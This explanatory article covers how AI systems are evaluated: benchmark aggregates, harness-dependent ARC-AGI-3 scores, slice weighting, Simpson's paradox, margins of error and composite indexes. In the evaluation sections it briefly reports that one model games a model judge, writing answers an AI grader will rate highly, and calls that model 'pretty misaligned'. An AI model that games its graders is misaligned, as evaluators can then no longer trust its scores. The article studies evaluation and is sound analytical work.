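# Aggregate Benchmark Scores and Human-Labelled Slices in the Evaluation of AI Systems

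## Three ways to judge an AI system

Evaluating an AI system means finding out how well it does what people want. Most systems evaluated today are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers evaluate a model to see whether it improves on the last one, buyers to choose between vendors, and researchers and governments to learn how far the technology has come.

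People judge AI systems in roughly three ways. The most visible is to track an aggregate score on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring answers, and an aggregate score is one number, usually an average, that summarises results over many items or many benchmarks. Leaderboards rank models publicly by such a score or by users' votes. The second way is vibe-testing, in which someone tries the model on their own work for an afternoon and forms an informal impression. The third is to have people label the system's outputs on a slice, which is a subset of cases that share a describable property, such as questions about drug doses for children. A human label is a person's judgement, under written instructions, of whether an output is right or good enough.

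### From one question to a leaderboard place

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. One question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. According to the answer key, it is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, uses questions of this kind in its Intelligence Index and runs a 1,000-item version of the exam called HLE-Diamond.

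The first step is to write a prompt that wraps the question in instructions, and to choose settings such as how long the model may reason and how random its choice of words is (the "temperature"). These choices affect scores. In one case, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, obtained a mean of 0.55 ± 0.03 over 16 runs, while another source had a different figure. Epoch AI attributes the difference to settings, and adds that those who run benchmarks often do not report the prompt or the temperature. The test also leaves out the person who would normally ask the question, who would have a reason for asking and could follow up.

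A model's output can vary between attempts at the same question, but HLE-Diamond gives credit for a single attempt, a rule known as pass@1. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right will score about the same as one that gets each question right half the time, though a user would treat the two very differently.

A second language model, the "Equality Checker", then grades each HLE-Diamond answer by comparing it with the key. Suppose the model under test had answered "radon, unless you count elements made in a laboratory". Many chemists would prefer that to the key, but it would very likely score zero. The grade records only right or wrong, leaving out the reasoning, the caveat and the seriousness of the mistake. Scoring rules can record more than this, as in another test in the same index that counts accuracy and hallucination (stating false things instead of admitting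 ignorance) as separate components.

Averaging then removes the information about which items a model got right or wrong. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes results on Humanity's Last Exam as a grid of 19 models (rows) and 1,792 items (columns), with a right or wrong mark in the 39% of cells that have data. An average reduces each row to one number, so two models can have the same average but fail on quite different items. In the Intelligence Index, HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so one of its 1,000 questions moves the total by a hundredth of a point.

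An aggregate score can also hide weakness in a whole subject. The current index weights four categories equally, and Raschka's category profiles list Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Someone who wanted the model for science and looked only at the total would expect twice its actual science score.

The third way is to use a model's leaderboard rank, which leaves out the score gaps between models and the cost of each result. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index at its maximum effort setting. One setting lower, the leading models were tied at 62.

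An aggregate score also has to measure the same thing over time to be useful for tracking progress. In June 2026, with version 4.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with a score of 63. By November the index was at version 5, and the leaders scored 62. The test changed between August and November, so the similar scores don't show that progress had stalled.

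### Who marks the answers, and what can go wrong

An automatic grader is a program that scores outputs without human judgement, for instance by running a test suite on the model's code. It costs little to run and gives the same output the same score every time, but it needs answers in a form that a program can check. In one component of the Intelligence Index, for example, models return Python functions, formulas or numbers, which a grading server checks.

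For free text, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The judge can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar wording, but it also makes mistakes, and a model can become good at producing answers that the judge scores highly. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, seems to Mowshowitz "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly".

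A human labeller can judge whether an answer would have helped the person who needed it, but human labelling is slow and expensive. Labellers also disagree with one another, so they need written instructions, and each item should preferably have a second labeller.

Whichever grader is used, a score can be wrong for different reasons, one of which is an error in the answer key. FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. When the key is wrong, a model loses the mark for a correct answer, and a more accurate grader would only apply the wrong key more consistently.

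A grade can also be wrong when the answer key is right, because the grader misread the answer. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the old graders had failed to credit some good answers, at about the same rate for most models.

A benchmark can also have correct answer keys and correct grades but unrepresentative items. Humanity's Last Exam required question writers to confirm that the leading models of the time got their questions wrong. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the resulting questions don't resemble anyone's everyday work. The deployment mix, which is the proportions in which different kinds of case occur in real use, is what matters to a user. A subject expert can correct a bad key, and a second reading of the graded outputs will find bad grades, but fixing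 unrepresentative items requires records of what people actually ask.

### Construct validity

A more basic concern is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A school could mark a spelling test perfectly and still mislead people by reporting the result as "writing ability".

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, applies the idea of construct validity to language models. A model that does well on a benchmark of "intelligence" is in some sense intelligent if the benchmark has high construct validity, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. The review includes a checklist for benchmark builders, though it acknowledges that concrete best practices are still hard to establish.

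Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which systems did well on the usual measures and then disappointed in use. In one, a health-care algorithm used cost to the insurer as a stand-in for patients' need for care, and Black patients were under-enrolled as a result. In another, coding systems scored high for passing tests, but nearly 40% of their solutions had security holes.

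Their remedy is to measure "utility", which they define as a person's capability after interacting with the system minus that person's capability before:

U = C_after − C_before

C is a list of indicators, such as the quality of decisions or how much someone remembers later, and it depends on the person, the goal, the setting and the time that has passed. The paper favours leaving U as a list because adding it up would hide information. This is hard to fault as a description of what evaluators would ideally like to know, but measuring it costs far more than scoring answers because it means following people over time. The 28 cases were picked because something went wrong, so they show that benchmarks sometimes mislead badly, but not how often benchmarks mislead.

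### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a headline score can leave out even when nobody has made a mistake. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The *Results* table kept by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100.00% in November 2026, with no test setup beside the score. The ARC Prize announcement that Mowshowitz quotes gives two scores, 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

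What differs is the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as "the software around a model". It determines which tools the model can reach and what it remembers between one request and the next. Under the Standard harness the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows too long it condenses the earlier part so that the model can go on using it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the full results for the model's predecessor, by the amount of reasoning the testers allowed:

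| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the model's score with the adapter. Without the adapter, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much the model reasons, and a little reasoning unexpectedly did worse than none.

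OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the mechanism is plausible and ARC Prize later found the same pattern in its own runs.

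According to ARC Prize, the two scores measure different things. The standard setup compares models from different companies under identical conditions. The adapted setup shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. Scores can mislead when they aren't labelled with the setup used. The results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in the same column, but much of the increase comes from a change of harness.

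The percentage measures how efficiently a player acts compared with a human baseline, not the share of games solved. People can solve every game, yet OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games are closed-ended and deterministic, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

### What each way is good for

An aggregate score is the cheapest way to compare dozens of models. Anyone with the same items and settings can repeat the measurement, and the score often falls when a developer breaks something important. Its weak point is the choice of what to measure. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, writes that the field understands much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks.

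Impressions are good for noticing what nobody thought to test. The reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra that Mowshowitz gathered were mostly negative. In his account, the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to do what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company has more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Nobody could have learned this from a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But people who post their reactions are not a random sample of users, and outsiders can't reproduce their experiences. Counting many users' votes between pairs of answers gives a larger sample, but it doesn't show why users preferred one answer to the other.

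Impressions and scores can also disagree. Mowshowitz finds the new Astra "pretty misaligned", meaning that it pursues something other than what its user intends. He also quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, on whose alignment measure the same model scored 37.6%, against a previous best of 9.3%. Much of that gain came from health-care and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Both observations may well be correct, because "alignment" covers both kinds of behaviour, and a model can be careful with patient records but still do something other than what a programmer asked for.

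Slices let evaluators examine each kind of case separately. Mondal and Bhardwaj imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that it passes 89% of coding tests and that tickets close 32% faster. A useful slice for such a company might be changes to login and payment code. Two security engineers could label 200 of these changes under the same written instructions. The company would then have a failure rate for the cases it fears most, defined well enough to measure again after the next update. The rate would have an error margin of a few percentage points and would not cover the rest of the code. Somebody would also have to think of checking login and payment code before the company could measure it.

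How far to trust each of these methods should depend on evidence. For aggregate scores, it matters whether people get more done with the higher-scoring model. For testers' judgments, it matters whether two people who try the same model agree, and whether each would give the same judgment a week later. For labelled slices, it matters how often they reveal a weakness that was hidden in the average. Because each label takes someone's time, it also matters how many are needed before the result is reliable enough to act on.

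## What an average can hide: the arithmetic

An aggregate score is a weighted sum of slice scores. If a benchmark divides into k slices that don't overlap, and a model scores s₁ on one slice, s₂ on another and so on, its aggregate score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where the weights w add up to 1. When an evaluator averages over all the items, each weight is the slice's share of the items. Often nobody chose these shares on purpose, because they follow from which questions the builders could find or afford to write. They are still weights, though, and other weights would be just as correct mathematically. The equal weights in the Artificial Analysis index are also a choice.

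### Choosing the weights

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, of which 900 are routine and 100 are hard. Model A gets 95% of the routine items right and 40% of the hard ones. Model B gets 92% and 60%. Their aggregate scores are

A: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40 = 89.5
B: 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 60 = 88.8

so A leads. Now suppose a company finds that 30% of its own cases are hard. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, B leads by 82.4 to 78.5, although neither model has changed.

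A is 3 points better than B on routine cases and B is 20 points better on hard ones, so their average scores are equal when the share of hard cases is 3 / (3 + 20), or about 13%. The benchmark has 10% hard cases, so A scores higher on it, but a company with only slightly more hard cases, anything above 13%, would do better with B.

To reweight a benchmark score to the deployment mix, an evaluator sorts a sample of real requests into the benchmark's slices and weights each slice's score by its share of the sample. This assumes that the hard items on the benchmark resemble the hard cases in the company's work. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of cases the benchmark lacks, because they have no slice score to weight.

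Weights can also reflect how much damage a failure does. Suppose only 10% of the company's cases are hard, as on the benchmark. B is the better choice if a failure on a hard case does more than 1.35 times as much damage as a failure on a routine one.

These numbers are invented and show only that a reversal is possible. If the model with the best average on a real benchmark is also the best in nearly every slice, changing the weights will rarely change the winner. Arithmetic can't show whether real benchmarks mislead people. That depends on how much real models differ from slice to slice and how far real use differs from the test.

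### When models face different cases

*Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes Simpson's paradox as a relationship between two variables that reverses when one splits the population into groups. This is a different problem from the choice of weights, though people easily confuse the two.

Suppose two models are in use and people have given them different mixes of work. Model A got 90% of its 900 routine cases and 50% of its 100 hard cases right, or 86% overall. Model B got 94% of its 500 routine cases and 56% of its 500 hard cases right, or 75% overall. A's overall score is 11 points higher, even though B did better on both kinds of case. A scored higher overall only because 90% of its cases were routine, compared with 50% of B's.

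Applying the same weights to both models fixes this. With half the weight on hard cases, B leads by 75 to 70, and with a tenth on them, it leads by 90.2 to 86. B leads with any shared weights because it is ahead in both slices. In the benchmark example, each model was better at something, so the winner depended on the weights.

A full Simpson reversal therefore can't occur on a benchmark where every model answers every item. It can occur when results are missing, as they are for most of the Stanford AIMS Lab's grid, or in records of real use, where people choose which system gets which job. Some authors use the term more widely. *De-paradox Tree* (2026) also counts reversals that arise because an effect differs between groups, even if the groups are mixed in the same proportions.

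*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem of unequal mixes in real data. It covers 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject, from five AI coding agents. Maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. The agents also did different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. An agent that mostly wrote documentation would therefore have a higher overall acceptance rate, whatever its ability.

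Here, however, the mix explains only part of the ranking. OpenAI's Codex had 77.9% of its requests accepted, and Devin, an agent from Cognition AI, had 61.6%. On bug fixes the rates were 83.0% and 45.6%. Fixes were roughly a quarter of each agent's work, so the gap on fixes accounts for more than half of Codex's overall lead. Devin had the higher rate on changes to tests, 64.7% to 59.6%.

The choice of which cases to count can matter as much as the weights. Pinna and colleagues kept only closed requests from projects with permissive licences, and only if someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed them. In that set, Copilot's acceptance rate was 68.0%, ahead of Devin's. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers all 33,596 requests in the same collection, and Copilot comes last there, with 43% merged. Codex's rate for changes to tests is 84% in the full collection, so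 Devin's lead on test changes may not hold outside the filtered set.

### Measuring how even a model's performance is

The weights matter less when a model does about equally well in every slice. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) propose HARMONY, a measure of this evenness that runs from 0 to 1, and recommend reporting it next to accuracy.

The calculation begins with a program that divides the benchmark into k subdomains, by grouping questions for which the model predicts similar words. Subdomain i has a share wᵢ of the items and a score sᵢ, and μ is the model's average over all the items. The next step is to calculate how close each subdomain's score is to the average:

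Kᵢ = exp(−((sᵢ − μ) / b)²)

Kᵢ is 1 when the subdomain's score equals the average and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The number b sets how quickly it falls. Each Kᵢ is then multiplied by the subdomain's share, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to 1:

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY is the entropy of these numbers, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread, divided by the largest value it could have:

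H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

It reaches 1 when all the p's are equal and approaches 0 when one subdomain has nearly all the weight. A low value can therefore mean that scores are uneven, that one subdomain supplies most of the questions, or both.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 open models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and found that it varied widely between benchmarks. Larger Qwen and Llama models performed less evenly than smaller ones, while larger Gemma and OLMo models performed more evenly. As two OLMo models were trained on more text, their evenness fell at first and then rose, though their average accuracy changed only slightly.

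They also tested how scores change when a benchmark becomes more balanced. They removed between 5% and 50% of the items, choosing those too similar to others, and removed more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Accuracy stayed about the same on the high-HARMONY benchmarks and often changed by a statistically significant amount on the low-HARMONY ones. The larger cuts could have explained this difference, so they repeated the test with the same cut for every benchmark, at five levels from 10% to 50%, and saw the same pattern. This is fairly good evidence that scores on uneven benchmarks depend on what the builders happened to include. It doesn't show which mix is right. A change that affected all models equally would also leave the ranking the same.

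In the formula, b is proportional to the typical spread of the subdomain scores, with a minimum of 0.02, so stretching all the gaps by the same factor usually leaves HARMONY unchanged. Models A and B from the benchmark example both get about 0.17, although A's two slice scores are 55 points apart and B's are 32. A model that scored 90% and 50% on two subdomains of equal size would get a perfect 1, because both scores are equally far from the average. Benchmarks with more subdomains will rarely be so symmetrical, but anyone who wants to know how large the gaps are still needs the slice scores. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present HARMONY as a complement to looking at subdomains separately.

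The result also depends on how the program draws the subdomains. When the researchers used a fixed division based on a general measure of text similarity, the new HARMONY values correlated strongly with the old ones (0.897) but differed by 0.109 on average. The overall pattern therefore holds, but a single value can easily move by a tenth of the scale. The labels can also be imprecise. The abstract describes ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, as overwhelmed by biology, but in one of the paper's breakdowns biology makes up 24.1% of the items, behind the very broad category "Scientific Principles and Processes" at 32.6%.

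### Leaderboards with adjustable weights

Another approach is to let readers of a leaderboard set the weights. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a leaderboard where users pick topics and criteria for judging answers, and the software recalculates how often each model wins. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a similar tool from the records of LMArena, a website where visitors see answers from two models and vote for the better one.

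On LMArena the weights depend on what visitors type. Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 votes, cast on 53 models from April to July 2025, into 53 mid-level categories. About 30% of the prompts were on software development and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those. A question about how many r's are in "strawberry" appeared 205 times.

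Each category's ranking was compared with the overall ranking using rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order). The correlation was over 0.93 for home maintenance and two other categories, so a user who cares about those can rely on the overall table with little loss. For data processing and analysis it was 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

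Users of the tool choose categories from a tree, exclude parts that don't apply to them, and give some categories more weight. The ranking updates immediately, and users can open the actual prompts to check that a category contains what its name suggests. Ten people with experience of AI each tried it for about 45 minutes. One was choosing a model for teaching mathematics and excluded advanced topics the intended students would never reach. Another found that a favourite model, Claude Opus, did worse than Gemini Pro on the categories that mattered to them.

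Such a small study can show that people understand the tool and find uses for it, but not that they end up with better models. Jung and colleagues warn that users may set weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisation's biases. A user could also keep adjusting the weights until a favourite model comes first, so it would be wise to set them before looking at the ranking.

### Sampling error in small slices

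One participant in that study saw a Kimi model win every comparison in a mathematics-education category and ignored the result, because the category had so few votes. That was sensible. A slice has fewer items than the whole benchmark, so chance affects its score more. The usual 95% margin of error for a score s on n items is

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n)

At a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 items and about 5 with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

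Very small slices can produce reversals that mean almost nothing. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scores lower than the larger Qwen3-14B on a college physics test but higher on its electromagnetism questions, 83.3% to 66.7%. Electromagnetism makes up 5.9% of the test, which has about 100 questions, so the slice has about six questions and the two models differ by one answer.

The usual formula gives margins that are too narrow for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests in which they knew the true score. With 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every item right, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. They recommend a simple Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, a formula that still gives sensible results near 0% and 100%. By the Wilson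 formula, five right out of six is compatible with a true score between 44% and 97%, and four out of six with one between 30% and 90%. They add that each sub-task needs its own calculation, so the thousands of other items on a large benchmark don't make the score on a small slice more certain.

The US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the first concerns a fixed set of questions and the second a broader population of similar questions. Most people want to know how a model would do on similar questions, so sampling error matters to them, though it doesn't affect the record of how the model did on those six physics questions.

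The same arithmetic applies to models A and B on the benchmark of 1,000 items. For a weighted score, the evaluator squares each slice's weight, multiplies it by that slice's variance, and adds up the results. The margins for the difference between the two models are then:

| Weight on hard cases | B's score minus A's | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (routine only) | −3.0 | ±2.3 |
| 10% (as on the benchmark) | −0.7 | ±2.5 |
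| 30% (the company's mix) | +3.9 | ±4.4 |
| 100% (hard only) | +20.0 | ±13.6 |

A's lead in the aggregate could easily be chance, while B's lead on hard cases is very unlikely to be, even though it comes from only a tenth of the items. The reversal at the company's own mix is still uncertain, because 100 hard items carry 30% of the weight there. The company should collect more hard cases before it switches models because of the reversal. These margins treat the two models' results as independent, but both models answered the same items, so comparing them item by item would normally give narrower margins.

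Noise also affects counts of reversals. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) defines a reversal rate as the proportion of comparisons in which a single task favours one algorithm and the aggregate favours the other. If two algorithms were equally good at every task, chance alone would make close to half of the tasks disagree with the aggregate. The paper therefore gives the rate an error margin by repeatedly resampling both the patients and the tasks.

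### False alarms when there are many slices

An evaluator who tests many slices is likely to find at least one that looks bad by chance. Suppose two models are equally good everywhere, and someone tests 20 slices for a difference at the 5% significance level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

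The simplest protection against false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each is tested at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also makes real weaknesses harder to detect. For a slice of 100 items at 50% accuracy, the margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 15.

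Pinna and colleagues applied this correction to 64 comparisons of coding agents. Each comparison needed a p-value below 0.078%, and six met that threshold, five on bug fixes and one on new features. Devin's lead over Codex on changes to tests was not among them, so it may well be chance. Even the six could be somewhat overstated, because the statistical tests did not account for many requests coming from the same projects.

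Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the comparisons overlap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. All the combinations answer the same items, so their results are correlated, and the 780 tests carry much less risk of a false positive than 780 independent ones would. For evaluations with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which accounts for the overlap by resampling the actual data many times to see how large the biggest difference becomes by chance alone.

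A correction for multiple testing works only if the evaluator knows how many tests there were. Someone who looks through all the results and tests only the one slice that looks bad has in effect tested every slice. Evaluators can avoid this by pre-specifying the slices, which means writing down which ones to test, and what would count as a problem, before seeing any results. They can still follow up a surprising slice they find afterwards, but should test it again on new data.

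Even with all these precautions, a study may support few firm conclusions about individual groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models, a random forest and a logistic regression, that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. It pre-specified 158 patient groups and used the Romano–Wolf procedure, with about 50,000 admissions for the main test. In nine groups the gap between the models was distinguishable from a pre-set minimum, but only one of the nine, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, was large enough for the test to have adequate statistical power. The most alarming estimate was for cardiac patients aged 80 or over, but that group was too small to support a firm conclusion. Simulations also showed that the method is less reliable for very small groups. Both models are much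 simpler than a language model, but small groups cause the same difficulty for any kind of model.

An evaluator with a fixed number of labels has to choose between measuring many slices and measuring a few precisely. With 2,000 labelled items, scores near 50% and a Bonferroni correction, the margin of error is about 15 points for each of 20 slices of 100 items, and about 6 points for each of five slices of 400. Automatic scores, or pooling information across similar slices, can shrink these margins, but a team with 2,000 labels will usually do better to pick the five kinds of case it worries about most.

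## Correlation studies: when benchmark rankings carry over

The choice of weights and slices matters less if the model that comes first on one test also comes first on most others. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made the best case that benchmarks have this property, or at least used to. He accepts most of the usual complaints: researchers tune their models to popular tests, the data contain quirks that a model can exploit, and scores often don't hold up elsewhere. But the field did make progress by competing on benchmarks, and Hardt's explanation is that they rank models reliably. The better of two models on one dataset is usually the better one on others, even though accuracy changes between similar datasets.

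### The ImageNet record

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the main benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected photographs. On one of the new test sets, the thirteen models that had scored highest on the original each lost 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points, and none moved more than one place in the ranking. The top two swapped places, but their new scores were 95.7% and 95.6%.

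New photographs of the same kinds of object are a fairly easy test of whether rankings carry over. Hardt's group built a harder one, ImageNot, from noisy web data. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes it as differing from ImageNet as much as possible, with only the size and the number of classes in common. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), Salaudeen and Hardt took six well-known algorithms that had each improved on the ImageNet record and trained them on ImageNot. Accuracy was much lower, but the gains from one algorithm to the next were similar, and the ranking was the same. Six models is a small sample, but they can be ranked in 720 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be luck.

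ImageNet achieved this despite obvious flaws. About 20% of its images have more than one plausible label. The usual scoring rule counts a prediction as correct if the official label is among the model's five guesses. A model that guesses two breeds of schnauzer, a mailbox and a street sign for a photograph of a dog in a street can therefore be marked wrong, even though every guess is reasonable. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* nevertheless finds that rankings are largely the same under different scoring rules, although finer comparisons depend somewhat on the rule.

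All these algorithms learned from the same training images. Language model developers, by contrast, each use their own mixture of web text, often a secret one, so a weaker model may have been trained on more questions like those on the test than a stronger one.

### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to give every model the same preparation. They first scored 61 open models from six families, as released, on 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions, continuing its training briefly on examples of the task, and scored it on the separate test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

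To compare the rankings they used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that looks at every pair of models and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the models as released, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, the average tau was 0.76, or agreement on about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Natural Questions Open, a test of factual question answering, had an average tau of only 0.23 with the other benchmarks before fine-tuning and 0.74 afterwards.

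Before fine-tuning, even benchmarks of the same skill didn't agree especially well. The two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55, barely above the average for all benchmarks, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.84. A buyer who uses one mathematics benchmark to choose a model may therefore be relying on a ranking that would be different on another.

This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the harmonious ranking measures what Zhang and colleagues call potential, and it can differ greatly from the ranking of the models as released. On Natural Questions Open, fine-tuning moved Qwen1.5-14B from around 50th of the 61 models to 14th, and moved GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with about a tenth as many parameters, from 36th to 49th. Qwen was therefore the better choice for a company planning to train a model on its own data, but GPT-2 was better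 for someone using one of the two unchanged on questions in that format.

Zhang and colleagues present the method as a complement to ordinary testing, which they still recommend for judging whether a model is ready to deploy. The method needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and access to the model's training, which some commercial providers don't easily allow.

The choice of models also makes agreement more likely. They range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. A buyer usually has to choose between a few strong models of similar ability, and two benchmarks that agree on 88% of all pairs could agree on a much smaller share of the pairs that buyer is comparing.

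### How composite indexes work

If benchmarks mostly agree, it makes sense to combine them. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes its Capabilities Index (ECI) as a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks. No model has to take all of them. The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. It assumes that each model has one capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, for how quickly scores rise with capability. A standard form of the relationship is

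expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose the slopes are all 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so its capability is 0. A newer model scores 88%, so its capability is 2. It also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 3. The newest model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. The oldest and newest models can now be compared, although they never took the same test. In practice, Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates all these numbers together and uses Bayesian statistics to express the uncertainty.

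The index's units are arbitrary; Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The index has no maximum, so it can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses it to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress, for which one good number is much more convenient than 41.

The Artificial Analysis index uses fixed weights, so readers can see exactly how much each test counts, but such an average is only fair if all the models took the same tests. The Epoch index derives its weights from the data. As a result, a benchmark that ranks models in an unusual order tends to get a shallow slope and has little influence on any model's capability score. This is sensible if the benchmark is noisy, but it also reduces the influence of a benchmark that measures something real that the other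 40 miss. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field.

Hardt also points out that adding weak models can change which model leads an index that combines ranks. Suppose an index averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats model B on two of them and loses on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's are 2, 2 and 1, still an average of 1.67. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores themselves avoids this problem, but Hardt argues that multi-task benchmarks in general still face a trade-off, in which more diverse tasks make the ranking more sensitive to changes that ought to be irrelevant.

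### One factor behind most scores

A single index loses little information if one underlying factor drives most results. Zhang and colleagues checked for such a factor with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. For the models as released, the first combination accounted for 70% of the variation and the next for 13%. After fine-tuning, the first accounted for 86%, and for the Qwen models alone it reached 93%.

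This factor may mostly reflect model size rather than general intelligence. In Zhang and colleagues' data, it rises with the amount of computation used in training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reaches a similar view using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of open models. The dominant factor in standard statistical models of these results appears to be a stand-in for the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, and these influence the scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods based on size and principal components.

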